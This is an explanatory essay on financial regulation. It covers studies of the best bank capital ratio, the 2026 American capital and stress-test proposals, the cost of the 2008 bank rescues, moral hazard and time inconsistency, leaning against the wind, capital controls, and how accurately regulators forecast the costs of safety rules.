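Banks lend out their capital like any other money, rather than setting it aside. A capital rule only limits how much of its lending a bank can fund by borrowing. The limit is looser than the ratios suggest, because regulators count safe assets at less than their full value. In 2014, the assets of major British banks were counted at 37% of their value on average, according to *Measuring the macroeconomic costs and benefits of higher UK bank capital requirements* (Brooke, Bush and colleagues, 2015), a Bank of England paper. At that average, a bank with a capital ratio of 10%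 has funded only 3.7% of its assets with its owners' money.

### Why more capital may raise the price of loans

Shareholders bear losses first, so they expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders do. Brooke and colleagues put the yearly cost of shareholders' money at about 11% and that of debt at about 1%. If a bank replaces debt worth 1% of its assets with shareholders' money, its yearly costs rise by 0.1% of its assets. Loans made up about 40% of British banks' assets, so recovering the whole sum from borrowers would add 0.25 percentage points to loan rates. Raising the risk-weighted ratio by one point requires a smaller change in funding and adds about 0.1 points to loan rates.

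The true increase is probably smaller still, because a company with less debt is safer and its shareholders and lenders accept lower returns. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in an ideal market without taxes, this effect keeps a company's total funding cost the same however much it borrows. Brooke and colleagues found in British data that it offset about half of the extra cost.

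Taxes account for part of the remaining cost. Banks can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends, so a bank with less debt pays more tax. The bank and its borrowers bear that cost, but the government receives the money, so it is doubtful whether society as a whole loses.

When loans cost more, firms invest less and the economy produces slightly less. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international banking standards, estimated this effect with 13 economic models. According to its report *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), each extra percentage point of capital raises loan rates by 0.13 percentage points and lowers output by a median of 0.09% across the models, with individual estimates from 0.02% to 0.35%. Output then grows as fast as before, but from a slightly lower level, so the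 loss recurs every year.

The Committee cautiously assumed that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers, and that shareholders would keep demanding the 1993 to 2007 average return of almost 15%, however safe the banks became. If shareholders had expected a 10% return, loan rates would have risen by only 0.07 percentage points. Banks could also have kept rates unchanged by cutting operating expenses by 3.5%.

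### The Basel Committee's calculation

The Committee made its assessment while it was drafting Basel III, the stricter standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Its calculation was

net benefit = (fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × output lost in a crisis) − output lost to dearer loans

To estimate the chance of a crisis, the Committee averaged the results of six models. Some compared the capital of national banking systems with their later crises, using data from 1980 to 2008. Others simulated losses spreading through a group of banks. At the starting capital ratio of 7%, the historical average, the models gave a 4.6% chance of a crisis each year.

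The Committee put the output lost in a crisis at 63% of a year's output, the median of earlier studies. The loss is so large because it builds up over many years.

Raising the ratio from 7% to 8% lowers the yearly chance of a crisis from 4.6% to 3.0%, a fall of 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying this by 63% gives a benefit of about 1.0% of output a year. The Committee's figure is 0.96%, probably because it used unrounded probabilities. Subtracting the cost of 0.09% from the Committee's figure leaves a net benefit of 0.87%. The table shows the results for higher ratios as a share of yearly output, all compared with a ratio of 7%.

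| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09% | 0.96% | 0.87% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27% | 1.98% | 1.71% |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54% | 2.50% | 1.96% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72% | 2.64% | 1.92% |

Each extra percentage point of capital costs the same but prevents fewer crises than the one before. A point is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.14 percentage points, which is the 0.09% cost of the point divided by the 63% loss from a crisis. Raising capital from 7% to 8% lowers the chance by eleven times that much. Raising it from 13% to 14% lowers the chance by only about 0.1 points, so it isn't worth the cost.

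The link between capital and crises is the weakest part of the calculation because it relies on past correlations and models of how banks fail. Still, the benefits of raising capital from 7% to 10% would match the costs even if capital prevented only a seventh as many crises as the models suggest. The case for going from 10% to 13% is weaker and would fail if the models overstated the effect by a factor of two.

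### How long the damage lasts

The best ratio also depends on whether output ever returns to its old path after a crisis. If output stays below that path by a share δ forever, and the discount rate is 5%, the total loss is

δ × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + …) = 21δ

A permanent 3% fall in output adds up to a loss of 63% of a year's output, and a permanent 7.5% fall adds up to about 158%. If the economy recovers completely, the median loss is 19%.

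| Effect of a crisis on output | Total loss | Best ratio | Net benefit at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 19% | 10% | 0.33% a year |
| Moderate and lasting | 63% | 13% | 1.96% a year |
| Large and permanent | 158% | 15% or more | At least 5.90% a year |

The Basel Committee gave less weight to the highest figure because a long slump can have other causes. Productivity may have been slowing anyway, and that slowdown may have helped cause the crisis. Economists can also exaggerate the loss by measuring it against a boom that could not have lasted. On the other hand, governments intervened heavily in most of the crises studied, and output would probably have fallen further without their help.

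The cost of a banking crisis remained uncertain after 2008. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, estimated the world's losses from that crisis at 90% of a year's output if a quarter of the fall in output in 2009 proved permanent, and at 350% if all of it did.

### Why the Bank of England chose a lower ratio

Brooke and colleagues applied the same formula to Britain and found that the best ratio was 10% to 14%. They converted the Committee's result to newer definitions, which made it 16% to 19%. Both ranges are for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money.

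Much of the difference comes from the cost of a crisis, which they put at 43% of a year's output. British output in 2015 was still about 10% below its earlier trend, but output had also fallen in advanced countries that had no banking crisis. After subtracting this general fall, they found that a crisis left output about 4% lower after six years. This comparison is sensible for Britain alone, but it leaves out the harm a British crisis does to other countries, which could be large because London's banks lend all over the world.

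Brooke and colleagues also expected new rules to make crises less costly. After 2008, Britain adopted a resolution regime, a procedure for imposing a failing bank's losses on its bondholders while its essential services keep running. To estimate its value, they compared 13 crises in which governments had dealt with failing banks quickly, such as Sweden's in the 1990s, with eight in which they had been slow, such as Japan's. Where governments acted fast, output was only 1% to 2% lower after six years. Brooke and colleagues assumed that Britain would do as well, which cut their estimate of the cost of a crisis by more than 60%. They also assumed that crises would become almost 30% less likely, because bondholders who expect to bear losses monitor risk more closely.

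The comparison could mislead if the governments that acted quickly also had easier problems to solve. The answer is sensitive to this and to the cost of funding:

| Change in assumptions | Effect on the best ratio |
|---|---|
| The resolution regime does not make crises cheaper | Up to 5 points higher |
| Extra capital costs as much as the Basel Committee assumed | About 4 points lower |
| Output lost while banks adjust to the rules never returns | 3 points lower |

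The two institutions disagree even more about how often crises happen. At a Tier 1 ratio of 8%, the Committee's models imply a 6.3% chance of a crisis each year, while Brooke and colleagues estimate 0.8% in ordinary times and 3.9% after a credit boom. One of Brooke and colleagues' two models, which used the recorded losses of 185 banks, produced so few crises that they had to scale up its estimates to match the historical rate of one every 25 years.

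Because the danger rises so much in a boom, they recommend a buffer that regulators raise when lending is growing fast and lower afterwards. This costs less than always holding enough capital for a boom, if regulators recognise the boom while it is happening.

### What later studies found

The Committee reviewed its own assessment and eight later studies in *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019). The table shows some of them. The third column gives the share of the extra funding cost that is offset because safer banks pay less for funding.

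| Study | Output lost in a crisis | Funding cost offset | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 2010 | 19–158% | None | 10–15% |
| Britain, 2013 | 140% | 45% | 16–20% |
| Bank of England, 2015 | 43% | 50% | 10–14% |
| United States, Federal Reserve Board, 2017 | 41–99% | 50% | 13–25% |
| United States, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2017 | 158% | 50% | 23.5% |
| United States, 2018 | 47% | None | 25% |
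| Sweden, 2017 | 180% | None | 10–24% |

The review concluded that the best capital ratio is probably similar to the 2010 estimate or higher. The evidence for an offset of around half is fairly good, which means the Committee overstated the cost of capital. The table also shows that the studies' results differ widely. The American study of 2018 used a low cost for crises and a high cost for capital, which should have favoured a low ratio, but it still arrived at 25%.

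Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement. The Committee's original range of 10% to 15% becomes 9.3% to 15.5% when converted to newer definitions for American banks, but 16% to 19% in the Bank of England's conversion for Britain. Differences between two countries' headline ratios may therefore reflect accounting rules.

Most of the studies come from central banks, which have an interest in showing that their rules work. Their estimates of how many crises capital prevents tend to be higher than academics' estimates, but so do their estimates of how much capital raises loan rates. If both are too high, the errors would partly cancel out.

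### Does capital prevent crises or soften them?

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and others challenged the assumption behind all these calculations. In a study of 90 banking crises in 17 countries between 1870 and 2013, they found that countries with more bank capital were no less likely to have a crisis but recovered better from one. *The costs and benefits of bank capital* later analysed the same data and found that, for each extra point of capital before a crisis, output grew 0.18 percentage points a year faster over the next five years, and lending also grew faster.

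If that is right, capital is a form of preparedness more than prevention, and its value again depends on how long the damage lasts. If it raised growth by 0.18 points a year for five years after a crisis and the gain in output then vanished, the total benefit would be 2.7% of a year's output. With a 4.5% yearly chance of a crisis, this is worth about 0.12% of output a year. The 0.18-point estimate is based on capital measured against total assets, without risk weights. On the Committee's figures, a point of that ratio costs roughly 0.13% of output a year, so the benefit would about equal the cost. If output instead stayed 0.9% higher permanently, the benefit would be about 0.7% a year, several times the cost.

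The finding may understate how much capital helps prevent crises. Regulators and investors often demand more capital when they see danger coming, which would hide a protective effect. The later analysis adjusted for recent changes in capital and still found no effect on the chance of a crisis, but this only partly corrects the problem. Rapid growth in lending remained the best warning sign.

The same data contain little evidence that capital holds back the economy in normal times. More capital went with significantly slower growth in lending in only 13 of 500 random samples of years far from any crisis. Chance alone would produce about 25 such results at the significance threshold used.

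### Lending and resilience since the rules took effect

If banks raised their capital ratios by five percentage points under Basel III, the Basel Committee's estimate implies that output is about 0.45% lower than it would have been. Spread over the years that banks took to adjust, that loss is too small to separate from the other influences on growth after 2008.

The pandemic was the first large shock after the new rules. In a speech criticising looser rules, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, credits both banks' stronger capital and massive government intervention with averting a financial crisis in 2020 (Barr, 2026, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*). Banks kept operating through a very deep recession, but governments were also supporting their borrowers, so nobody can tell how large the banks' losses would have been without that support.

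Two banks that failed in March 2023 had met their capital requirements shortly before. Silicon Valley Bank in California had reported a capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022. Its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose, but the rules allowed it to leave those losses, which were about as large as its capital, out of the ratio. It collapsed after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Credit Suisse also met its requirements before the Swiss government arranged its sale to a rival that month.

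These cases show that a high reported capital ratio gives a bank little protection when the ratio omits known losses or depositors have already lost confidence. The Credit Suisse case also weakens the argument for the Bank of England's lower range, because the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan and chose not to use it.

### The American proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators proposed revising the capital rules for American banks. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would use one method instead of two to calculate their requirements (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). Staff estimate that requirements would fall by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for medium-sized ones and 7.8% for smaller ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). These are percentages of the existing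 requirement, so a 4.8% cut would lower a required ratio of 10% to about 9.5%.

Regulators wanted to remove overlaps between requirements and avoid unintended effects, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). If two rules cover the same risk, banks pay twice for the same protection. Supporters of looser rules also argue that strict ones push lending to private funds and other firms outside the banking system. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 2010 that such a shift could reduce the benefits of capital. Barr answers that banks had promised more than $2.6 trillion in credit to other financial firms by late 2025 and would share those firms' losses.

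Barr cast the Federal Reserve's only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026), he supports several changes but objects to their combined effect. Together with an earlier change to a separate limit on borrowing, the proposals would cut the Tier 1 requirement of the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. He also counts more than 20 places where the proposals are weaker than Basel III. Barr had led an attempt to raise the requirements in 2023, so he was defending his own approach.

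One dispute is over the capital surcharge for the largest banks, which depends partly on their short-term borrowing from other financial firms, funding that can disappear in a panic. The Federal Reserve meant this borrowing to make up 20% of the score that sets a bank's surcharge, but it came to about 30% because banks used more of it than expected. The proposal would restore the 20%. Barr replies that the risk turned out to be larger than regulators had thought, which is a reason to keep the higher share.

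Suppose the required capital ratio fell by 6%, from 12% to about 11.3%, and all banks reduced their capital to match. The table uses each set of earlier estimates to give a rough idea of the effects, as shares of yearly output.

| Estimates used | Gain from cheaper loans | Expected loss from more crises |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, lasting damage | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| Basel Committee, temporary damage | 0.06% | 0.04% |
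| Bank of England, ordinary times | 0.01–0.04% | 0.01% |
| Bank of England, after a credit boom | 0.01–0.04% | 0.07% |

In an economy that produces about $32 trillion a year, 0.06% of annual output is about $20 billion and 0.14% is about $44 billion. The cut looks reasonable if crises do only temporary damage, or if times are ordinary and the resolution regime works, but it looks like a mistake if the damage lasts or a boom is under way. Barr believes a boom was under way in 2026, and the timing is the strongest part of his case.

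He also argues that slightly too much capital costs little, while slightly too little can be very expensive. The Committee's figures only partly support this. Compared with its best ratio of 13%, the net benefit is lower by 0.04% of output at 15% and by 0.09% at 11%. The loss becomes severe only much further down, reaching 1.09% at 8%. A small cut from a high level therefore carries a modest risk, but several cuts in a row could become dangerous.

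The gain also depends on what banks do with the money. They could lend more cheaply or pay it out to shareholders. After the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests in 2026, large banks announced record dividends and share buybacks, according to 鲍 (Bao), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a news report in Chinese. If banks pay the money out to shareholders, the public bears the extra risk and gets little in return.

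### The stress-test changes of September 2026

In those annual tests, called stress tests, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary severe recession and sets part of its capital requirement accordingly. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to change the tests, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, that part of a bank's requirement will depend on the average of its last two results.

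The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Steadier requirements save banks money, because a bank that can't predict next year's figure has to hold extra capital in case it rises. Industry groups, which had sued for more openness in December 2024, welcomed the new rules.

In March, Barr estimated that the capital proposals would cut requirements for medium-sized banks by 3% on their own and by 5.2% with the stress-test changes. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that overall requirements will barely change, though the claim and his estimates may cover different parts of the package.

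Even if the average level stays the same, the tests could become less useful. A bank whose estimated losses rise from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets would need capital for only 4%, the average of the two, in the first year, just when its risks have grown. Barr warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would learn to adapt to the published models and that the tests would stop keeping up with new risks. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed leaving that year's requirements at their old levels instead of updating them from the new test.

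Barr has suggested separating stress tests from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. The Federal Reserve could then invent a new, unexpected scenario every year without changing how much capital banks have to hold. Banks would have little reason to game the test, but regulators would need another way to make a bank raise capital when the test found a weakness.

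## What bank rescues cost and how expecting them changes behaviour

Capital rules cost a little every year, while a government that rescues failing banks pays only when a crisis comes. Whether rescues are cheaper overall depends on their full cost and on how banks and their lenders behave when they expect a rescue.

### What the 2008 rescues cost

In *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), the economist Deborah Lucas estimates that the American rescues of 2008 had a direct cost of about $500 billion, or 3.5% of American GDP in 2009. Many people, however, concluded that the rescues had cost nothing. Barack Obama said in 2012 that the government had recovered "every dime used to rescue the banks", and by September 2018 the news organisation ProPublica had counted a profit of $97 billion.

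The profit reported on a bank rescue is the cash that came back minus the cash that went out. Suppose a government puts $100 million into a failing bank, with an 80% chance of getting back $110 million and a 20% chance of getting back nothing. The average return is $88 million, so the rescue has an expected cost of $12 million when the government makes it. If the bank recovers, the cash accounts will show a $10 million profit, even though no private investor would have accepted those terms.

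The working paper *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) estimates what each rescue was worth at market prices when the government committed to it. This "fair value" is higher than the average loss because investors charge extra for the risk of losses in a slump, when money is scarce, and taxpayers bear the same risk. The estimates add up to $498 billion.

| Programme or institution | What the government did | Cost |
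|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Took over two companies that bore the risk on more than $5 trillion of mortgages | $311 billion |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) | Put money into banks, the insurer AIG and carmakers | $90 billion |
| Federal Housing Administration | Guaranteed risky mortgages for too low a fee | $60 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Made emergency loans | $21 billion |
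| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insured more deposits | $10 billion |
| Small Business Lending Fund | Put money into small banks | $6 billion |

The choice of method matters most for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By 2014, the government had paid $187 billion into them and collected $245 billion, a cash profit of $58 billion. In 2006, Lucas and a colleague had used share prices, which were stable at the time, to estimate the expected cost of rescuing them at $8 billion over the next ten years. A $311 billion rescue once every 25 years would cost an average of $124 billion a decade, so either such rescues are much rarer than banking crises or the share prices barely reflected the risk.

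Parts of the $498 billion estimate are rough. The TARP figure, for example, includes Lucas's guess about future spending. But two independent teams valued the early TARP payments at $64 billion and $78 billion, which is close agreement for a time when markets were barely working. Claims that the rescues cost many trillions are much less accurate, because they count all the money at risk as lost. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending put trillions of dollars at risk, but borrowers had to provide collateral that protected the Fed from most losses.

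The subsidy also varied widely between banks. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas, 2024) puts it at $19.5 billion of the $45 billion Citigroup received and $1.75 billion of the $25 billion Wells Fargo received. Creditors who had lent without collateral benefited most, while shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost nearly everything.

Lucas thinks $500 billion is large enough to ask whether the rescue could have cost less, but small enough to doubt that ending all rescues would be worth the burden of the rules required. If a crisis happened every 25 years, rescues on this scale would cost an average of 0.14% of GDP a year. The Basel Committee estimates that each extra percentage point of bank capital costs 0.09% of GDP a year, so the savings from ending rescues would cover only about one and a half points. Lost output is the stronger reason to prevent crises,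 because the Committee's middle estimate of it is 18 times the cost of the rescues.

### The case for acting afterwards

Before 2008, most central bankers thought it better to clean up after a financial crash than to restrain the boom before it. *Macroprudential Regulation Versus Mopping Up After the Crash* (Jeanne and Korinek, 2013) calls this view the Greenspan doctrine, after Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006.

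There are good arguments for waiting to rescue banks until a crisis comes. A capital rule binds every bank every year, even those that would never have failed. A rescue costs money only in a crisis, and the government can aim it at the institutions in trouble and adjust its size as needed. For example, Congress authorised $700 billion for TARP, but the Treasury paid out only $439 billion. Officials also struggle to tell a dangerous boom from a healthy one. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supporters of cleaning up afterwards feared that central banks would keep reacting to false alarms and hold growth below its potential for years.

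A good rescue lowers W, the term in the break-even formula for the cost of a crisis to a government that has waited. An early measure then saves less, so its break-even probability rises. The TARP payments to large banks seem to have been good value in this sense. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the payments raised the value of the banks' shares and debts by $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion.

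### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

But W and the yearly chance of a crisis both depend on what people expect. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no formal guarantee beyond a credit line at the Treasury, yet investors assumed the government would save them and so lent to them at low interest rates. A company has a reason to borrow more if its interest rate stays low however risky it becomes. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking more risk when they expect someone else to bear the loss.

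A government could try to prevent moral hazard by announcing that it will never rescue a bank. Suppose the failure of a large bank would cost the economy $30 billion and a rescue would cost $10 billion. The bank is careful if it expects no help, and has a 1% chance of failing each year, but if it expects a rescue it borrows more and the chance rises to 5%.

| Policy | Yearly chance of failure | Cost if the bank fails | Expected cost per year |
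|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to rescue, and everyone believes it | 1% | $30 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Rescue, as everyone expects | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Limit the bank's borrowing, and rescue it if it still fails | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion plus the cost of the limit |

Refusing to rescue a bank is cheaper than rescuing it, provided that people believe the refusal. But once the bank is failing, the government can save $20 billion by breaking its word. Lenders foresee this and don't believe the promise, so the government ends up with the $0.5 billion policy of rescuing. This problem is called time inconsistency because the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later. Limiting the bank's borrowing avoids the problem, and in this example it is the cheapest policy if the limit costs less than $0.2 billion a year.

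The result depends on how strongly banks respond to the expectation of a rescue. If it raised the chance of failure only to 2%, rescuing would cost $0.2 billion a year and would be better than a believable refusal. The response is hard to measure because banks take risks for many other reasons. The Cato Institute reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that the government guarantees 79% of American banks' liabilities, openly or by implication. This estimate measures the extent of the protection, but not how much extra risk banks take because of it.

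### The deposit guarantees of 2023

The American government has repeatedly gone beyond the limits it set on deposit insurance. When the bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, regulators protected all its depositors, whatever the size of their accounts. In October 2008 the government raised the limit from $100,000 to $250,000. Congress then passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose stated aim was to end bailouts.

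On 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, regulators guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank in New York, but did not protect the two banks' shareholders. More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, by value, had been over the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, valuing the bonds at face value even if their market price had fallen.

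The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits had cost $16.3 billion and charged this to other banks, mostly large ones. Lucas does not count a rescue as a bailout if the industry reliably pays the full cost afterwards, so by her definition taxpayers did not bail out these depositors. But the fee does little to reduce moral hazard, because depositors who had put millions into a weak bank lost nothing, while other banks, including some that had managed their risks well, bore the cost.

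The sum was about 0.06% of a year's American output. If a banking crisis costs 63% of a year's output, a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one was enough to justify the guarantee. At those odds, almost any government would step in. The calculation leaves out the guarantee's effect on later behaviour, which a promise not to intervene is supposed to prevent.

### A model with both tools

In Jeanne and Korinek's model, a government can restrict borrowing before a crisis, help borrowers during one, or do both. Borrowers take on debt in the first period. In the second, they receive an uncertain income and may need new loans, secured by an asset such as a house. They repay everything in the third.

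The crisis comes from a spiral. If incomes are low, borrowers have less to spend and the price of the asset falls. Lenders then lend less against it, so borrowers cut their spending again and the price falls further. While credit is tight, a borrower's spending is

c = (m + s) / (1 − φ)

where m is income minus the debt that is due, s is help from the government, and φ is the share of the asset's value that lenders accept as security. If φ is 0.9, every dollar of lost income cuts spending by $10, and every dollar of help raises it by $10.

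People borrow too much in this model even if they expect no help, because each borrower ignores the effect of their own debt on everyone else's asset price. The government can correct this with a cap on debt or a tax on borrowing. If its help takes the form of cheaper new loans, the best tax rate is

τ = φG / (1 + G)

where G is the economic harm from raising one more dollar of rescue money, averaged over good and bad outcomes. If φ is 0.9 and G is 20 cents, the best tax is 15%. The tax has to be higher if the government pays off part of people's old debts, because then those who borrow more can expect more help.

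The formula also shows when later action alone is enough. The best tax is zero if rescue money costs the economy nothing to raise (G = 0) or if there is no spiral (φ = 0), as long as the help doesn't reward old debts. The published version, *Macroprudential Regulation versus mopping up after the crash* (Jeanne and Korinek, 2020), adds another case, in which a promise of emergency loans is so believable that no panic starts. Outside these cases, the government should use both tools, because the first small limit on borrowing and the first small rescue each make crises noticeably milder and do almost no harm.

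A well-chosen limit on borrowing also solves the problem of time inconsistency. Borrowers can't take on extra debt in the hope of a rescue, so the government is free to give whatever help is best when a crisis comes. If lenders can evade the limit, for instance by moving business outside the regulated banks, the government should commit to smaller rescues and help only through cheaper new loans. Without a borrowing limit before the crisis, paying off old debts can leave people worse off than no intervention.

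Jeanne and Korinek also find that a rescue fund built up from a tax on borrowers is no use against a crisis that hits everyone at once, because borrowers take on more debt to make up for what they pay in. Such a fund can still help when banks fail one at a time.

In their numerical example, the best tax is 16%. About a third of the total gain comes from the early limit and two thirds from the later help. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so the split does not measure any real economy. They also assume that the government knows the right level of debt and can enforce it without side effects, which favours early action. Farhi and Tirole (2020), in *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation*, use a different model and also conclude that regulation and public support for banks work best together.

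### Raising interest rates before a crisis

A badly chosen early measure can cost more than it saves. Some central bankers have argued for "leaning against the wind", which means keeping interest rates higher than inflation and unemployment require to restrain a credit boom. Svensson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind*, finds that this usually does more harm than good.

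Svensson considers a rise in interest rates of one percentage point that lasts a year. Unemployment goes up by as much as half a point, and three years after the start it is still 0.3 points higher than it would have been. A crisis adds another five points whenever it comes. Svensson measures the harm by squaring the amount by which unemployment exceeds its normal level, so deep slumps count for much more than mild ones. In normal times, the extra 0.3 points cause harm of 0.3² = 0.09. In a crisis, they raise the harm from 5² to 5.3², an increase of about 3.1, which is about 34 times as much.

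In his model, the chance of being in a crisis in any given quarter is 6.4%. For the policy to break even three years on, it would have to lower that chance to about 5.4%. The historical estimates he uses imply a fall of at most about 0.4 percentage points, because higher interest rates slow debt growth only slightly. Debt later returns to its old path, and after six years a crisis is slightly more likely than it would have been without the policy.

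The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, objected that a single interest-rate rise is a poor test and that central banks should restrain credit steadily over the whole cycle. Svensson replied that he also worked out the best continuing policy, which was slightly lower rates. François Gourio, Anil Kashyap and Jae Sim found that slightly higher rates are best, but they assumed that a crisis does the same damage however weak the economy already is. Even then, those rates reduce the yearly chance of a crisis only from 2.08% to 2.02%. Svensson's assumption about the damage is more realistic, though he also assumes that a crisis always adds five percentage points to unemployment. A central bank that starts with higher rates has more room to cut them, which might soften the crisis.

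Newer evidence suggests that the effect of raising interest rates depends heavily on timing. In *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises*, Jiménez, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2026) studied 17 countries over 150 years and found that raising rates made a banking crisis more likely, but only after a long period of cuts. When a central bank had cut rates for years and then raised them during a boom in credit and asset prices, the chance of a crisis within three years was 36%. With only the boom or only that pattern of rates, it was about 10%. Raising rates late in a boom can therefore set off the crisis it is meant to prevent. But they also found that long periods of cuts made such booms more likely, which supports the argument for restraining credit from the beginning.

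The study *Leaning Against the Wind* compares several policies and finds a net benefit from tightening macroprudential rules, which limit risk across the whole financial system, but a net loss from raising interest rates. A cap on mortgages relative to house prices, for example, restrains risky home loans without making it more expensive for a factory to buy machines.

### Limiting foreign debt before a shock

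Governments in poorer countries face a similar choice over foreign debt. A firm that earns rupees but owes dollars needs more rupees to repay its debt when the rupee falls. By the time investors are leaving and the currency is falling, firms have already borrowed, so controls on foreign borrowing have to be in place beforehand.

In 2013 the Federal Reserve signalled that it would buy fewer bonds, and investors pulled money out of many emerging markets. *Preemptive Policies and Risk-Off Shocks in Emerging Markets* (Das, Gopinath and Kalemli-Ozcan, 2021) compared countries that had tightened controls on capital flows before this shock with countries that had not. The extra interest that a country pays compared with the United States, after allowing for expected changes in the exchange rate, rose by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points less in the countries that had acted early. Early controls on money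 leaving the country had the opposite effect. NBER's *Preemptive Capital Controls and Macroprudential Policies* (2022) suggests that foreign lenders may have wanted to be paid for the risk of being unable to withdraw their money.

Countries that acted early may also have been more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. Firm-level evidence from India makes the effect more believable. Acharya and Vij found in *Regulating Carry Trades* that Indian firms borrowed more in foreign currency when American interest rates were low compared with Indian ones. After regulators tightened a cap on the interest rates firms could pay on such loans, this pattern disappeared, and the riskiest firms cut back most. Foreign-currency borrowing left firms' share prices exposed to falls in the rupee in 2013, but not during the 2018 oil price shock or the COVID-19 outbreak.

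Lower interest costs alone may not justify capital controls. If a country has to borrow 10% of its GDP in the year after a shock, an interest rate 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points lower would save it 0.14% to 0.22% of GDP. If such shocks happen about every seven years, as in 2013 and 2020, the saving averages 0.02% to 0.03% of GDP a year. The controls also deprive firms of cheap foreign loans in the years between shocks. *Leaning Against the Wind* likewise found only small net benefits from tightening capital controls. Controls would be worth much more to a country where a falling currency could bankrupt many firms at once.

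## What industrial safety rules cost, at the start and as later additions

Deciding whether a precaution is worth taking requires a forecast of its cost. These forecasts are easier to check for factory safety rules than for bank capital rules, whose effect on output is too small to observe. Regulators publish forecasts of what safety rules will cost, and researchers can later find out what firms spent.

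### Do regulators overestimate costs?

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast costs with actual costs for 28 rules. Most of the rules came from two American agencies, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But the two agencies' forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. In a 1999 draft of the paper, which covered 25 rules, their unit cost forecasts were too high for six rules, too low for six and within about 25% for seven.

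The two results are consistent because total cost is unit cost multiplied by quantity. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each and cut their emissions by 75 tons each. It forecasts a total cost of $20 million for 7,500 tons, or about $2,700 a ton. If a cheaper filter halves each factory's bill, the total falls to $10 million and emissions still fall by 7,500 tons. If half the factories ignore the rule, the total also falls to $10 million, but emissions fall by only 3,750 tons and each ton still costs about $2,700.

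If a filter costs half as much as expected, the rule still prevents the same harm, so the break-even probability falls. If half the factories ignore the rule, the cost and the harm prevented both halve, and the break-even probability stays the same. Total cost is below the estimate in both cases, so an overestimate of total cost is a poor reason to think that a rule was a bargain.

Much of the error in cost estimates for American federal rules came from misjudging how much the rules would reduce hazards. OSHA overestimated the reduction for five of its eight rules in the draft and underestimated it for none. Before its 1972 asbestos rule, it assumed workers were inhaling more asbestos than they were. Its coke oven rule cost much less in total than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply, although each unit of reduction cost more than expected. In such cases, the agency overestimated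 both the benefits and the costs.

Some forecasts were too high for other reasons. Agencies often have to name an existing technology that firms could use, and firms then find something cheaper. Agencies also tend to soften a rule late in the process without revising its cost estimate. Firms that will have to pay complain if an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain if it is too high. Unit cost estimates were too high for seven of eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let firms choose how to comply, which makes their costs harder to predict.

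Time also lowers costs. While EPA spent two years preparing its rule on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, firms worked intensively on substitutes. One substitute had no commercial production method in 1986, but by 1991 manufacturers were putting it in most new American car air conditioners. Harrington and colleagues suggest that a rule issued at once might have cost roughly what the early forecasts predicted. The delay helped because firms expected a rule, which gave them more reason to look for substitutes.

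All these comparisons cover only direct spending. They leave out managers' time, abandoned investments and the effects on other industries, which add another 30% to 50% in some economic models of regulation as a whole.

### Biased forecasts or merely bad ones?

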